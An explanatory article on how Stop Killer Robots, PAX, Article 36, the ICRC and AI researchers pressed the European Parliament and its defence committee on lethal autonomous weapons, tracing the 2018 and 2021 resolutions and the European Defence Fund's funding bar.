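# How Stop Killer Robots, the Red Cross and other groups pressed the European Parliament and its defence committee on autonomous weapons

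## Who pressed Parliament on autonomous weapons, and what could Parliament do?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them "killer robots". Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed governments for a treaty against them. Several of its members also lobbied the European Parliament, the EU's elected assembly, and SEDE, the Parliament's body for security and defence. The Red Cross and many AI researchers also wanted limits, though not always the same ones.

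### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts a weapon as autonomous if no person chooses the specific target, according to its position paper (ICRC, 2021). Navies already use weapons that fit this definition, such as air defence systems on warships. Once the crew switch the system on, it fires whenever its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as that of an incoming missile. Nobody on board chooses the particular missile or the moment of firing. A remote-controlled armed drone does not fit the definition, because an operator chooses the target and triggers the strike.

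The argument concerns only the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target, so it doesn't matter whether a drone flies itself to the area. In its 2018 statement to UN talks, *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, the ICRC set aside autonomy in movement and navigation as irrelevant.

The difference between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons can still be small. Some borders and military bases have remote-controlled sentry guns that pick out human targets automatically but fire only when a person authorises the shot. According to the ICRC, a software upgrade or just a change of doctrine could turn many remote-controlled systems into autonomous ones.

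Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over target selection and attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave the campaigners' fullest account of what this means in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The operator should understand the surroundings and the system, and have enough time to think. The system should behave predictably and let a human step in after activation. There should also be limits on where it operates, for how long and against what. The campaign conceded that none of these is enough alone, and left negotiators to decide which to write into law.

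The campaign was firmer about the wording. A few states preferred to talk of human "judgment" or "intervention", which the campaign thought weaker than "control". It wanted the word "meaningful" included to rule out superficial control, such as that of a soldier who has two seconds to approve whatever appears on a screen. Governments can endorse "meaningful human control" and still disagree about nearly every actual weapon.

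### Where a treaty would come from

The obvious place to make law on autonomous weapons was Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties. States add rules to the CCW through protocols. Campaigners cite Protocol IV, which bans laser weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently, because states agreed on that ban pre-emptively. The CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2016 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

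The states in the CCW talks decide by consensus, so in practice one determined government can stop the rest. In November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the CCW's review conference, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding law.

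The interest in the European Parliament makes sense given that rule. Parliament has no vote in Geneva, but EU governments do, and a resolution is a way to put pressure on them. Daan Kayser of the Dutch peace organisation PAX made roughly this argument in PAX's *European parliament for killer robot ban*, expecting the Parliament's 2018 resolution to "add to the momentum toward the next step".

### What the campaigners asked for

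PAX belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition counted more than 300 organisations working in over 70 countries. Only a few of these organisations matter much for Brussels.

PAX did the most visibly European work. It wanted an international ban, published a report in 2017 on European countries' positions, and organised public debates and parliamentary meetings with other European peace groups. Article 36, a British group specialising in weapons law, contributed much of the thinking about target profiles that the campaign later used, then studied EU military spending. Article 36's *The European Defence Fund* urged states to commit to negotiating a legally binding instrument.

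Human Rights Watch was coordinating the coalition as of 2020, and its lawyer Bonnie Docherty drafted the 2019 treaty paper with law students at Harvard. Amnesty International, which was much better known to the public, backed the demand for a ban. In 2018 Amnesty said that most states at that April's CCW meeting supported new international law but several key states opposed it, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*.

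AI researchers mostly campaigned through open letters. In the best known, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2015, they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This is close to the campaign's demand, but a ban on only offensive weapons would still allow systems such as the warship's missile defence.

The campaign's own demand changed shape in 2019. In March of that year the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) was still asking the CCW experts for a pre-emptive ban, and told them it could not support political declarations, codes of conduct or anything else short of new law. The November treaty paper kept the insistence on law but took the ban apart into three kinds of obligation:

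- a general duty on states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war;
- prohibitions on systems that are unacceptable by their nature, such as those too complex for their users to understand;
- positive duties covering every other system that selects and attacks targets, for example that operators understand a weapon before they activate it, or that it runs only for a set time in a set area.

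A simple ban depends on how it defines the weapons. A broad definition would include missile defences that navies will never give up, while a narrow one would let states design weapons that fall outside it. To avoid this problem, the campaign proposed covering every weapon whose sensors determine what it attacks, but with different rules for different weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on the draft, described the scope as broad but the actual restrictions as narrow and aimed at future systems.

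The paper still ended with a call to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) repeated in its answers to frequently asked questions. The campaign thought the positive duties would in effect make it unlawful to use any system as a fully autonomous weapon. The paper also went further than a ban on uncontrolled weapons by suggesting that a treaty could outlaw systems that select and attack people, whether or not a human has meaningful control of them.

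Stop Killer Robots changed its slogan later than its position. By 2025 it was describing its aim as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, and it had widened its work to AI systems that help soldiers choose targets. Any influence the campaign had on EU texts would therefore appear as a ban in 2018 and, by 2021, possibly as a ban with duties attached.

### The Red Cross position, by date

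The ICRC is not a member of the campaign, and for years it asked for less than the campaign did. It first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, without saying what legal form they should take.

The ICRC still held that position in 2018. It told the expert group that the group's overall purpose should be "to agree limits on autonomy in weapon systems". It held that law and ethics both require a minimum level of human control, and that a weapon beyond human control would already be unlawful. It pressed states to spell out what "meaningful" or "effective" control involves in practice. It said only that ethical concerns would "perhaps" preclude weapons that attack people, and it did not call for a treaty.

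On 12 May 2021, the ICRC called for new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It recommended prohibiting those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against persons. It said states should restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance by keeping the weapons away from civilians. It also wanted humans to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time. In *Autonomous weapons* (2022), the ICRC asked governments to take concrete steps towards treaty negotiations.

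The ICRC's position looks much like the campaign's 2019 paper, which also outlined bans on unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and duties for the rest. The ICRC was blunter about systems that target people, recommending a prohibition where the campaign had said only that a treaty "could" contain one.

The ICRC published its recommendations for binding rules on 12 May 2021, so they cannot have shaped Parliament's January 2021 resolution on military uses of AI or the regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint military research and development. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is dated 29 April 2021. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal and entered into force on 12 May. Legislators could have borrowed from the ICRC's older language about critical functions and human control, which had been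 in circulation for years.

### What Parliament could do

The Parliament is weakest in defence. *The extent of the European Parliament's competence in Common Security and Defence* (Moser and Blockmans, 2022), a study that SEDE requested, reviews the Parliament's powers one by one. The EU cannot pass laws under its common security and defence policy. National governments run that policy and make most decisions unanimously. The Parliament cannot give orders to a national army or stop a government from buying a weapon.

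Parliament also cannot make a treaty. It has some say over agreements the EU itself concludes. The Council, where the governments sit, needs Parliament's consent for certain kinds, such as association agreements, and must keep it informed about the rest. But the CCW's states parties would decide whether to adopt a new CCW protocol.

The Parliament's remaining power is mainly a right to be heard. Under Article 36 of the Treaty on European Union (unrelated to the British campaign group Article 36), the EU's foreign policy chief must consult the Parliament regularly and ensure that its views are "duly taken into consideration". Members can put questions and recommendations to the foreign policy chief and the Council, and they debate the policy twice a year. They can also pass resolutions, which state the Parliament's position but do not bind governments. Moser and Blockmans think these tools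 have some influence, since a resolution can push a subject up other institutions' agendas, but they warn against confusing that with making law.

Funding is the exception, because the Parliament usually legislates jointly with the Council where defence overlaps with industrial policy, according to its fact sheet *Common security and defence policy*. The two institutions adopted the European Defence Fund regulation this way, and it is binding law. This gave campaigners one narrow route to a legally binding rule, since a condition on EU funding still leaves governments free to pay for the same weapon themselves.

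SEDE did not control that route, because the Parliament gave the fund's regulation to its industry committee. The Foreign Affairs Committee supplied one of the opinions. SEDE was then only a subcommittee of Foreign Affairs, as it had been since 2004, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). The Parliament's rules vaguely defined its role as assisting its parent committee.

Moser and Blockmans counted more than a dozen public hearings that SEDE organised or co-organised between 2019 and the spring of 2022, about 15 studies it commissioned, and six own-initiative reports, which members write without waiting for a legislative proposal. Five of the six reports led to resolutions of the full Parliament and the other to a recommendation. Hearings give outside groups a chance to speak on the record, and while a report is still in draft, these groups can ask members to amend it.

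SEDE became a full committee in January 2025. Parliament voted for the change on 18 December 2024, with effect from the first day of its next plenary session (*Amendment of Annex VI*, 2024). Planas and Patterson (2025), in *European Parliament set for overhaul as four new committees are established*, date that session to 20–23 January, so the change took effect on 20 January. The new committee first met a week later, and Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025) reported that its exact responsibilities were still in dispute with the foreign affairs and industry committees.

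SEDE has 43 members, and its remit now includes defence research and international disarmament agreements, both of which bear on autonomous weapons. Its new status shows in who tabled two reports. The Foreign Affairs Committee tabled the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025) that came out in February, while SEDE tabled the December report in its own name. In 2018 and 2021, any campaigner who won SEDE's support had the backing of only a subcommittee.

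### What records of lobbying exist

Few records of meetings with lobbyists exist for 2018. Before 2019 only individual members disclosed such meetings, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Agence Europe reported that an earlier vote had allowed rapporteurs (the members who steer a text through the Parliament) to publish a list of the lobbyists they met, but had not required them to do so.

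On 31 January 2019, members of the European Parliament voted 496 to 114 to require rapporteurs, the "shadow" rapporteurs who follow a text for the other political groups, and committee chairs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists "for each report" (European Parliament, *EP Rules of Procedure*, 2019). The rule took effect on 11 February 2019, according to COMECE (2019), which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU. Transparency campaigners in ALTER-EU's *European Parliament votes to clean up its act on lobbying* welcomed it as the first glimpse of who was trying to influence the Parliament on specific issues.

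That came five months after the September 2018 resolution. An earlier start might not have helped much, because political groups tabled that resolution jointly and it had no rapporteur. The January 2021 resolution began as a committee report, so the duty covered the members in charge of it.

Ordinary members still did not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and most did not. Transparency International EU found at one point in the term that began in 2019 that 259 of 704 members, about 37%, had published at least one lobby meeting. Many of the others had no duty to publish, so the figure does not show how many members broke the rule. After a corruption scandal, the Parliament extended the duty to every member from 1 November 2023. It also required members to attach to each report a declaration of the outside input they had received, according to its announcement *Parliament strengthens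 rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*.

An empty meeting log for 2018 is therefore no evidence that PAX or anyone else stayed away from Parliament. It also makes a campaigner's claim to have persuaded a member that year very hard to check. Published invitations to speak are better evidence, as is wording that appears first in a campaign paper and later in a Parliament text.

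## How did campaigners' demands get into the 2018 resolution?

Parliament had already called for a ban more than four years before its September 2018 resolution. On 27 February 2014 members voted 534 to 49 for a resolution on armed drones that also urged EU governments to outlaw fully autonomous weapons "which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". The Greens/European Free Alliance group (the Greens) sponsored it with support from other parties, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament resolution a first*. The campaign believed this was Parliament's first call for such a ban. The vote came less than three months before CCW states held their first meeting on the subject.

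Most of that resolution was about drones. *The EU and emerging technologies*, from Nonproliferation eLearning, quotes a passage in which members condemned drone strikes outside a declared war as illegal unless the state concerned or the UN Security Council had agreed to them. Members who cared only about drones had good reason to vote yes, so the 534 votes are a poor measure of how many wanted the ban.

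Members repeated the demand on 5 July 2018, in a recommendation to the Council on the coming session of the UN General Assembly. They wanted governments to adopt a common position urgently and to work for a worldwide ban on "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force". The vote was 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. The Greens also influenced this text, which included their proposal that the EU pay special attention to armed robots. Only about 65% of those voting supported it, compared with roughly 90% in 2014, but both votes were on wider packages, in this case the EU's approach to the whole session.

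The September 2018 resolution dealt with autonomous weapons alone, so the vote on it is better evidence of what members thought about them.

### From seven motions to one

The resolution came out of a debate in the full Parliament, not from SEDE or any other committee. Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, opened the debate on 11 September with a statement on autonomous weapons. After such a statement, political groups can table motions for a resolution to close the debate, and the groups that can agree then negotiate a joint motion to replace their separate ones. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, lists seven separate motions and then a joint one. Members adopted the joint text on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

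The resolution had no rapporteur and no committee stage, so campaigners needed a political group to take up their demands and persuade the other groups to accept them. Time was also short, because the Greens and the centre-right tabled their motions only a week before the vote.

A broad coalition of political groups was behind the joint text. The European Parliament's official English summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), lists six: the left-wing GUE/NGL, the Greens, the Social Democrats, the liberals, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the Eurosceptic EFDD. Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* also gives the number as six. The French summary, *Résolution sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes* (2018), adds a seventh, the European Conservatives and Reformists.

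In a press release the day before the vote, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), the Greens/EFA group said it had initiated the agenda item and spent months "putting pressure on other political groups" to accept a debate and a resolution. The group had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) also names the Greens as sponsors, but the campaign was their ally.

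Still, the claim fits what the Greens did in 2014 and July 2018, and much of their motion reappears in the final text. The only evidence for the months of pressure behind the scenes is the group's own account.

### What the Greens and the EPP each wanted

*Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018) set out the Greens' position. *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) set out the position of the EPP, then the largest group. Both motions are dated 5 September 2018. Their opening lists of references overlap so much that one group probably worked from the other's draft, or both from a common one.

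The Greens and the EPP listed the same earlier Parliament texts, including the 2014 drones resolution, but only the Greens described them as calls for a ban. The Greens also cited statements by the ICRC and the work of Stop Killer Robots, which they said had the support of 70 organisations in 30 countries, including Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Amnesty International. They added two open letters from AI researchers and company founders, and a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions. The EPP cited none of these and, apart from Parliament's own texts, relied on EU statements in Geneva and papers by governments.

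The Greens asked for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human involvement. They also wanted to stop the research, development and production of such weapons. The EPP wanted a working definition and a common EU position, but did not ask for a ban. It warned that Europe could lose its technological edge if it adopted "too many self-imposed restrictions" and other powers ignored similar rules.

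The EPP's proposed definition would have done more than that warning to weaken any ban. Under it, a weapon would count as autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to change its own "in-built logic", disregard its original task and alter its rules of engagement, all without human interaction. A treaty using this definition could have banned almost nothing, because armies are unlikely to order a weapon built to disregard its task. A drone that hunts for anything matching a stored profile, and strikes without asking anyone, would fall outside the definition because it does what its programmers intended.

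The EPP used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". Badell and Schmitt (2022), in *Contested views*, credit Article 36 with introducing the term in the Geneva talks, where it helped diplomats move past a stalled argument about what autonomy means. By 2018 the phrase had spread well beyond the campaign, but people who used it did not always mean what the campaigners meant. For the EPP, control was meaningful if the operator could change the system's task or break off an attack to comply with the law of war. That definition would cover an operator who watches a weapon choose its own targets and can stop the attack, but the campaign's stricter definition might not.

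The EPP also insisted on legal and ethical training for everyone who would operate "future autonomous weapon systems", which implies that someone would have such weapons. The Greens wanted the resolution sent to the UN Secretary-General, while the EPP preferred NATO's Secretary General.

### What ended up in the adopted text

Members adopted the definition that the Greens' side wanted. It described lethal autonomous weapons as those "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets", as quoted in EST Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025). The definition depends on what the human does, however sophisticated the machine. "Meaningful human control" was Article 36's phrase, and the ICRC had used "critical functions" for years. Members had therefore adopted the vocabulary of the two bodies that had done most to frame the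 issue, although both terms were common in Geneva by then and members could have taken them from there.

The resolution also reworded Parliament's earlier position. In 2014 members had objected to weapons enabling strikes "without human intervention". *Killer robot ban* (2018), by the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quotes a 2018 passage in which members recalled having repeatedly called for a ban on weapons enabling strikes "without meaningful human control". The change brought Parliament closer to the campaign, which thought "intervention" too weak a word.

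On the treaty, the campaign's main gain was a clause urging Mogherini and EU governments to work towards "international negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). The Greens' draft had simply asked for a ban. The adopted version asks governments only to get talks started, but it is firmer about the legal form. The words "legally binding" excluded the political declaration that France and Germany were then promoting with the support of the EU's delegation in Geneva, as Barbé and Badell describe in *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They conclude that the Parliament was challenging the delegation's position.

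The clause on a common EU position appears to combine proposals from the Greens and the EPP. The Greens had asked for a position guaranteeing human control over critical functions while a weapon is in use, in time for the CCW meeting in November 2018. The EPP had asked for one with provisions on meaningful human control, and set no deadline. Members settled on "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems, including during deployment", and kept the November deadline. They also kept the Greens' paragraph on excluding such weapons from EU defence funding, in very similar words.

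The EPP got at least some of the exemptions it wanted. Members agreed, in the EPP's wording, that "automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems" do not count as lethal autonomous weapons. They also declared that none of the weapons EU forces then operated were lethal autonomous weapons. The EPP's draft had said the same of allied forces, but the European Parliament's summary does not mention allies. The line that human involvement and oversight are central to lethal decisions also matches the EPP's motion.

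The word "automated" may be the most valuable of these gains. There is no agreed line between an automated weapon and an autonomous one, whereas a remotely operated drone is clearly not autonomous. A government that wanted to keep a particular system could call it automated and cite the resolution. Members also wrote that autonomous weapons range from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to learning machines that decide whom to fight. Some missiles would fit both that description and the exemption. Groups that disagree often settle a joint text this way, by including both sides' sentences and leaving the conflict for later.

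The EPP had also asked for a more explicit exemption for weapons designed to defend ships, troops or populations against fast threats such as incoming missiles. It added that a human should still make any decision to fire on an aircraft with people aboard. The official summary does not mention missile defence and omits most of the resolution's opening references, so it does not show whether the final text included this exemption or the Greens' references to the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots.

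The final resolution kept its reference to Heyns's report. *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (University of Pretoria, 2018) called his research one of the main sources cited. "Underpins" is the university press office's word, and a citation proves only that the drafters knew the report and wanted its authority. In 2013 Heyns had recommended a moratorium on development, which is weaker than the prohibition members were now demanding, though by 2018 he too was calling for a complete ban. The report's influence came earlier, when it put the subject on the UN's agenda, and Barbé and Badell describe how the campaign used it to begin pressing for a new rule.

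The resolution did not adopt the EPP's definition. The EPP's warning about self-imposed restrictions is also absent from the official summary and from the clauses that campaigners and reporters quoted. Judging by these documents, the Greens got most of the demands into the resolution, but the EPP limited what they covered. There were five other motions, however, so a phrase that matches the Greens' draft could also have come from the Social Democrats or the left.

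### The researchers' letters

AI researchers had the most visible success in the resolution, given that they had not written to Parliament at all. Members cited two open letters and a pledge:

- The letter of July 2015, the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban, had more than 3,000 signatures from researchers in AI and robotics. They argued that it had become feasible to deploy autonomous weapons.
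- The letter of 21 August 2017 came from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, who addressed it to the UN. They warned of a third revolution in warfare, with fighting on an unprecedented scale and too fast for people to follow.
- In the 2018 pledge, 240 technology organisations and 3,089 individuals promised never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2017 letter had the clearest effect on the wording. Members gave it a paragraph of its own and quoted the founders' appeal to governments to "prevent an arms race in these weapons". The Greens had already devoted a paragraph of their motion to the letter, so the reference fairly clearly came from them. The quoted lines are vaguer than the resolution, though, since governments might try to prevent an arms race without banning anything.

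The pledge does not appear in the Greens' motion of 5 September, but it was in the text that members adopted a week later. Another group must have proposed it, or somebody must have added it during the negotiations.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped create the letters, told Conn that it was "great to see politicians listening to scientists and engineers". In *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, counted itself among those whom members had cited, although the clause it reproduced names no signatory. Neither Conn nor CHAI describes any contact between the researchers and members of Parliament. Even without such contact, the letters could help politicians who already wanted a ban, because signatures from thousands of experts make it harder to dismiss the idea as science fiction or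 as a hobby of peace groups.

### The debate and Mogherini's reply

Most members who spoke on 11 September supported the resolution on grounds of human rights and humanitarian law, according to the Reuters journalist Daphne Psaledakis. Bodil Valero, the Greens' spokesperson on security, argued that humans should never give machines power over life and death.

Some members worried that if the EU gave up these weapons and others did not, its soldiers might one day face an enemy with faster weapons. The EPP had given the same warning in writing. The worry applies less to the international ban members were asking for than to a unilateral one, because a treaty would also bind the other countries that joined it. But Conn noted that the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel had taken the strongest stances against a ban at the UN meeting that August. If they stayed out, the worried members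 would have been right about the imbalance, and supporters would have had to argue that the ban was worth having anyway.

Other members feared that legislation would hold back AI for everyday use. The fear had some basis, since the software that lets a civilian drone recognise a person could also help a weapon find one. But the resolution was not legislation, and it concerned weapons. The Greens' draft had also included research among the things to prevent, while Parliament's press release after the vote listed only "the development and production" of autonomous weapons. The change may have been a concession to these members, though no public account explains it.

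Mogherini took the subject seriously and told members that it was not a debate about science fiction. She gave them the EU's position in four points, which the EU's diplomatic service summarised in EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018):

- international law applies to all weapon systems;
- humans must take the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable;
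- the CCW is the right place to discuss and regulate these weapons;
- policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI.

With the last point, Mogherini answered the members who were worried about innovation. She said scientists must be free to work, knowing that nobody would use their discoveries to harm innocent people. She also pointed to her Global Tech Panel, a group from the technology world that first met in June 2018, and said it included some of the AI experts who had been "most vocal" about autonomous weapons. Researchers who cared about the issue could therefore reach the EU's foreign policy chief without going through Parliament.

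None of the four points committed Mogherini to a treaty. The diplomatic service still wrote that the resolution "reflected" her position, which is only partly right. Members agreed with her about human control and accountability, but they also wanted negotiations on a binding prohibition. Her choice of forum, the CCW, was also awkward for them because it decides by consensus.

Mogherini said she would raise autonomous weapons with EU defence ministers, and in November 2018 she spoke about them at the European Defence Agency's annual conference. Humans "must always remain in control of the use of lethal force", she said there, according to Defense News' *EU members seek common ground on autonomous weapons* (2018). She said work was under way on a first set of guiding principles, and she wanted governments, industry and civil society to cooperate closely on it.

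## What happened to those demands in the 2021 texts?

Campaigners' language appeared in two EU texts in 2021. In a non-binding resolution of 20 January on civil and military uses of AI, members of Parliament were less consistent about a ban than they had been in 2018. The European Defence Fund regulation of 29 April is law and governs what the EU may pay for, but it covers far fewer weapons than campaigners wanted.

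### The January 2021 resolution

The resolution started in the Legal Affairs Committee. Its rapporteur, Gilles Lebreton, belonged to France's National Rally and sat with the far-right Identity and Democracy group (ID). He wanted recommendations on AI in "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health", according to *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Members had voted on autonomous weapons alone in September 2018, but this vote also covered facial recognition, social scoring, robot-assisted surgery and self-driving cars.

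Lebreton's draft was fairly mild on weapons. He wanted human control over all military uses of AI, so that a person could correct or halt a system and disable it if it behaved unexpectedly. He also wanted every decision to be traceable to someone accountable for it, as Tigner reported in *No 'human-out-of-the-loop' for autonomous weapons, says new European Parliament report*.

Many of the changes other members then proposed resembled the campaigners' demands. Parltrack lists 135 amendments to the draft. The adopted resolution includes, almost unchanged, one calling for an EU-wide strategy against these weapons and "a ban on so-called 'killer robots'". It also includes one recalling Parliament's earlier calls for a common EU position and for negotiations on a prohibition. The committee added the word "meaningful" to Lebreton's original line on human control.

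But members kept a version of Lebreton's view that some LAWS could be legal. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an official European Parliament summary of the resolution, they wrote that such systems should be a last resort and lawful only under "strict human control".

These statements conflict. In 2018 members had defined LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control, so a LAWS under strict human control could not exist. The new sentence makes sense only if LAWS now has a wider meaning, such as any weapon that can find and attack a target alone, supervised or not. On that reading, members wanted to ban the unsupervised weapons and allow the others under conditions. The committee had taken roughly that position in December 2020, when, Tigner reported, it wanted an international ban on any arrangement that leaves humans out of the loop.

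Members also defined meaningful control, which they had not done in 2018. They said a human must always have the means to correct, halt or disable the system. This is close to the definition that the centre-right EPP had failed to get into the 2018 resolution. It is weaker than the campaign's definition, because it would allow a soldier to have an off switch but no time to think about whether to use it.

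### Why the Socialists and Democrats voted against it

Members adopted the resolution by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. That is about 53% of those voting, compared with about 83% in September 2018. One of the largest groups voted no because it found the text too weak, so the drop does not by itself show a collapse in support for a ban.

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) said the report failed to respect Parliament's 2018 position and crossed "a clear red line" on human control in military use. Marcos Ros Sempere, the group's shadow rapporteur for the report, accused ID and the conservatives of trying to "muddy the waters" around a complete ban on killer robots.

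The group's second complaint was unrelated to weapons. Its legal affairs spokesperson, Tiemo Wölken, wanted a moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities and said the group could not support the report without one. The adopted text only invited the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess what a moratorium would entail. So the Socialists and Democrats might have voted against the report even if they had agreed with all of its text on weapons. They may also have disliked giving a far-right rapporteur a success, since their short statement mentions the far right three times.

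Their complaint about the weapons paragraphs was partly fair, since the 2018 resolution contained nothing about LAWS being lawful as a last resort. But members had not dropped the ban either. One campaigner, Elizabeth Minor of the British group Article 36, told members that March that "We were very pleased to see strong support" for a treaty in both resolutions (Minor (2021), in *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons*). She may have been partly polite, as a guest at a parliamentary hearing. Still, a ban on uncontrolled weapons with conditions on the rest broadly resembles the campaign's own 2019 proposal, although the campaign's conditions were much stricter.

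The final vote is therefore a poor measure of support for a ban. Some members who wanted a firmer ban voted no, and some who voted yes may have done so because of the "last resort" wording or because they cared about AI in hospitals. Parliament's membership had also changed at the 2019 election. In February 2022 members again insisted on negotiations for a binding instrument to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons", as Article 36 records, so it is unlikely that most had given up on the idea a year earlier.

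### The foreign affairs side, and the missing campaigners

The Foreign Affairs Committee, SEDE's parent, gave the defence view on Lebreton's report, and SEDE gave no opinion of its own. As an associated committee, Foreign Affairs had a stronger say than the other committees that gave opinions. Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal, drafted its opinion, which the European Parliament's procedure file dates to 9 July 2020, five days before Lebreton's draft.

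Paet's draft came closer than Lebreton's to the campaign's idea of control, because it stressed that the operator needs full situational understanding and that the system must be predictable. Paet also asked states to assess how AI-enabled weapons could benefit their security, arguing, as governments that oppose a treaty often do, that fewer human errors might improve compliance with the law of war.

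Foreign affairs members tabled 67 amendments with differing aims. They used one to recall that Parliament had already called twice for a ban, another to warn that authoritarian states would ignore Europe's rules and gain a military advantage, and a third to ask the EU's foreign policy chief to pave the way for global negotiations on an arms control regime for AI. The final report, *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle*, which Lebreton (2021) tabled on 4 January, includes that last request nearly word for word.

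The most radical proposal was an amendment in the Civil Liberties Committee for an immediate ban on all autonomous weapons, "not just fully autonomous weapons". The reasons given were that "meaningful" oversight is hard to define and harder to monitor in war, and that negotiators could spend years on the definition while armies deployed the weapons. This is a serious objection to the campaign's approach, which depends on that definition. But such a ban would presumably also cover the missile defences on warships, and few governments would sign it.

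Another Civil Liberties amendment quoted the 2017 letter from robotics and AI company founders, which had its own paragraph in the 2018 resolution. The opening references and recitals of Lebreton's report cite that resolution but no open letter, campaign group or Red Cross paper.

There is no record of campaigners meeting Lebreton or the six shadow rapporteurs, who were in charge of the text. All seven had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists on the report, but Parltrack's page on it shows none. The site may not have collected them, so this is weak evidence that no meetings took place. The only other evidence of the campaigners' influence is the text's wording, but by 2020 members could have copied "meaningful human control" and the call for a ban from their own earlier resolution.

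### The funding bar in the European Defence Fund

The regulation bars the fund from supporting work on weapons that international law already prohibits. It separately bars funding for projects to develop LAWS if people would have no "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets the weapons select and engage when "carrying out strikes against humans". Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

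Article 36 calls this the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Anna Turek, a Parliament lawyer who wrote the group's 2024 paper in a personal capacity, argues that legislators would not have added the second exclusion if they had thought existing law was sufficient. That may be right, but legislators also add rules as a precaution, and the 27 governments may have agreed for different reasons.

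The idea may go back to 13 March 2018, when Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate for the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, the fund's predecessor. Gahler and colleagues cited that mandate in the EPP's draft resolution six months later, alongside Parliament's earlier positions on drones and human rights. The citation shows that members considered the mandate relevant to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show what they had asked for in the mandate.

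The later steps are clearer, because Article 36 compared successive versions of the fund's regulation:

- The Commission mentioned autonomy only in the preamble to its proposal. Funding for weapons "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" should depend on how international law developed.
- Parliament added a ban on funding to the articles themselves. Its first version used the same definition of these weapons as the September 2018 resolution.
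- The final version added the word "possibility", the limit to strikes against humans, and the exception for early warning and countermeasures.

The final preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, keeps the link to developments in international law but replaces the Commission's example with the new prohibition. If states ever agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons, the fund's rules should therefore follow it.

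Campaigners and their allies had asked for a wider exclusion. In 2018 Greens/EFA wanted the fund to spend nothing on research and development of killer robots, and the resolution that September included a similar demand. Parliament's first amendment would have met most of this demand, but the final clause meets some of it.

At least one of the narrowing changes, the defensive exception, probably came from Parliament rather than from the governments that negotiated the final text with it. The 2018 resolution had already exempted weapons designed to defend forces and populations against "hostile missiles, munitions and aircraft", as Kulueva and Bidas quote it in their paper for EST Think Tank. That was the EPP's wording, so the EPP did get its missile-defence exemption into the resolution. A 2020 amendment listed by Parltrack also describes the exception for countermeasures as part of Parliament's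 position on the fund. The other two changes look more like something governments would want, but no public document shows who proposed them.

Governments also made a concession. Some had resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva, but all 27 then voted to put it into EU law, and campaigners can fairly quote that back to them. The governments gave up little, though, because the funding bar doesn't apply to their own budgets.

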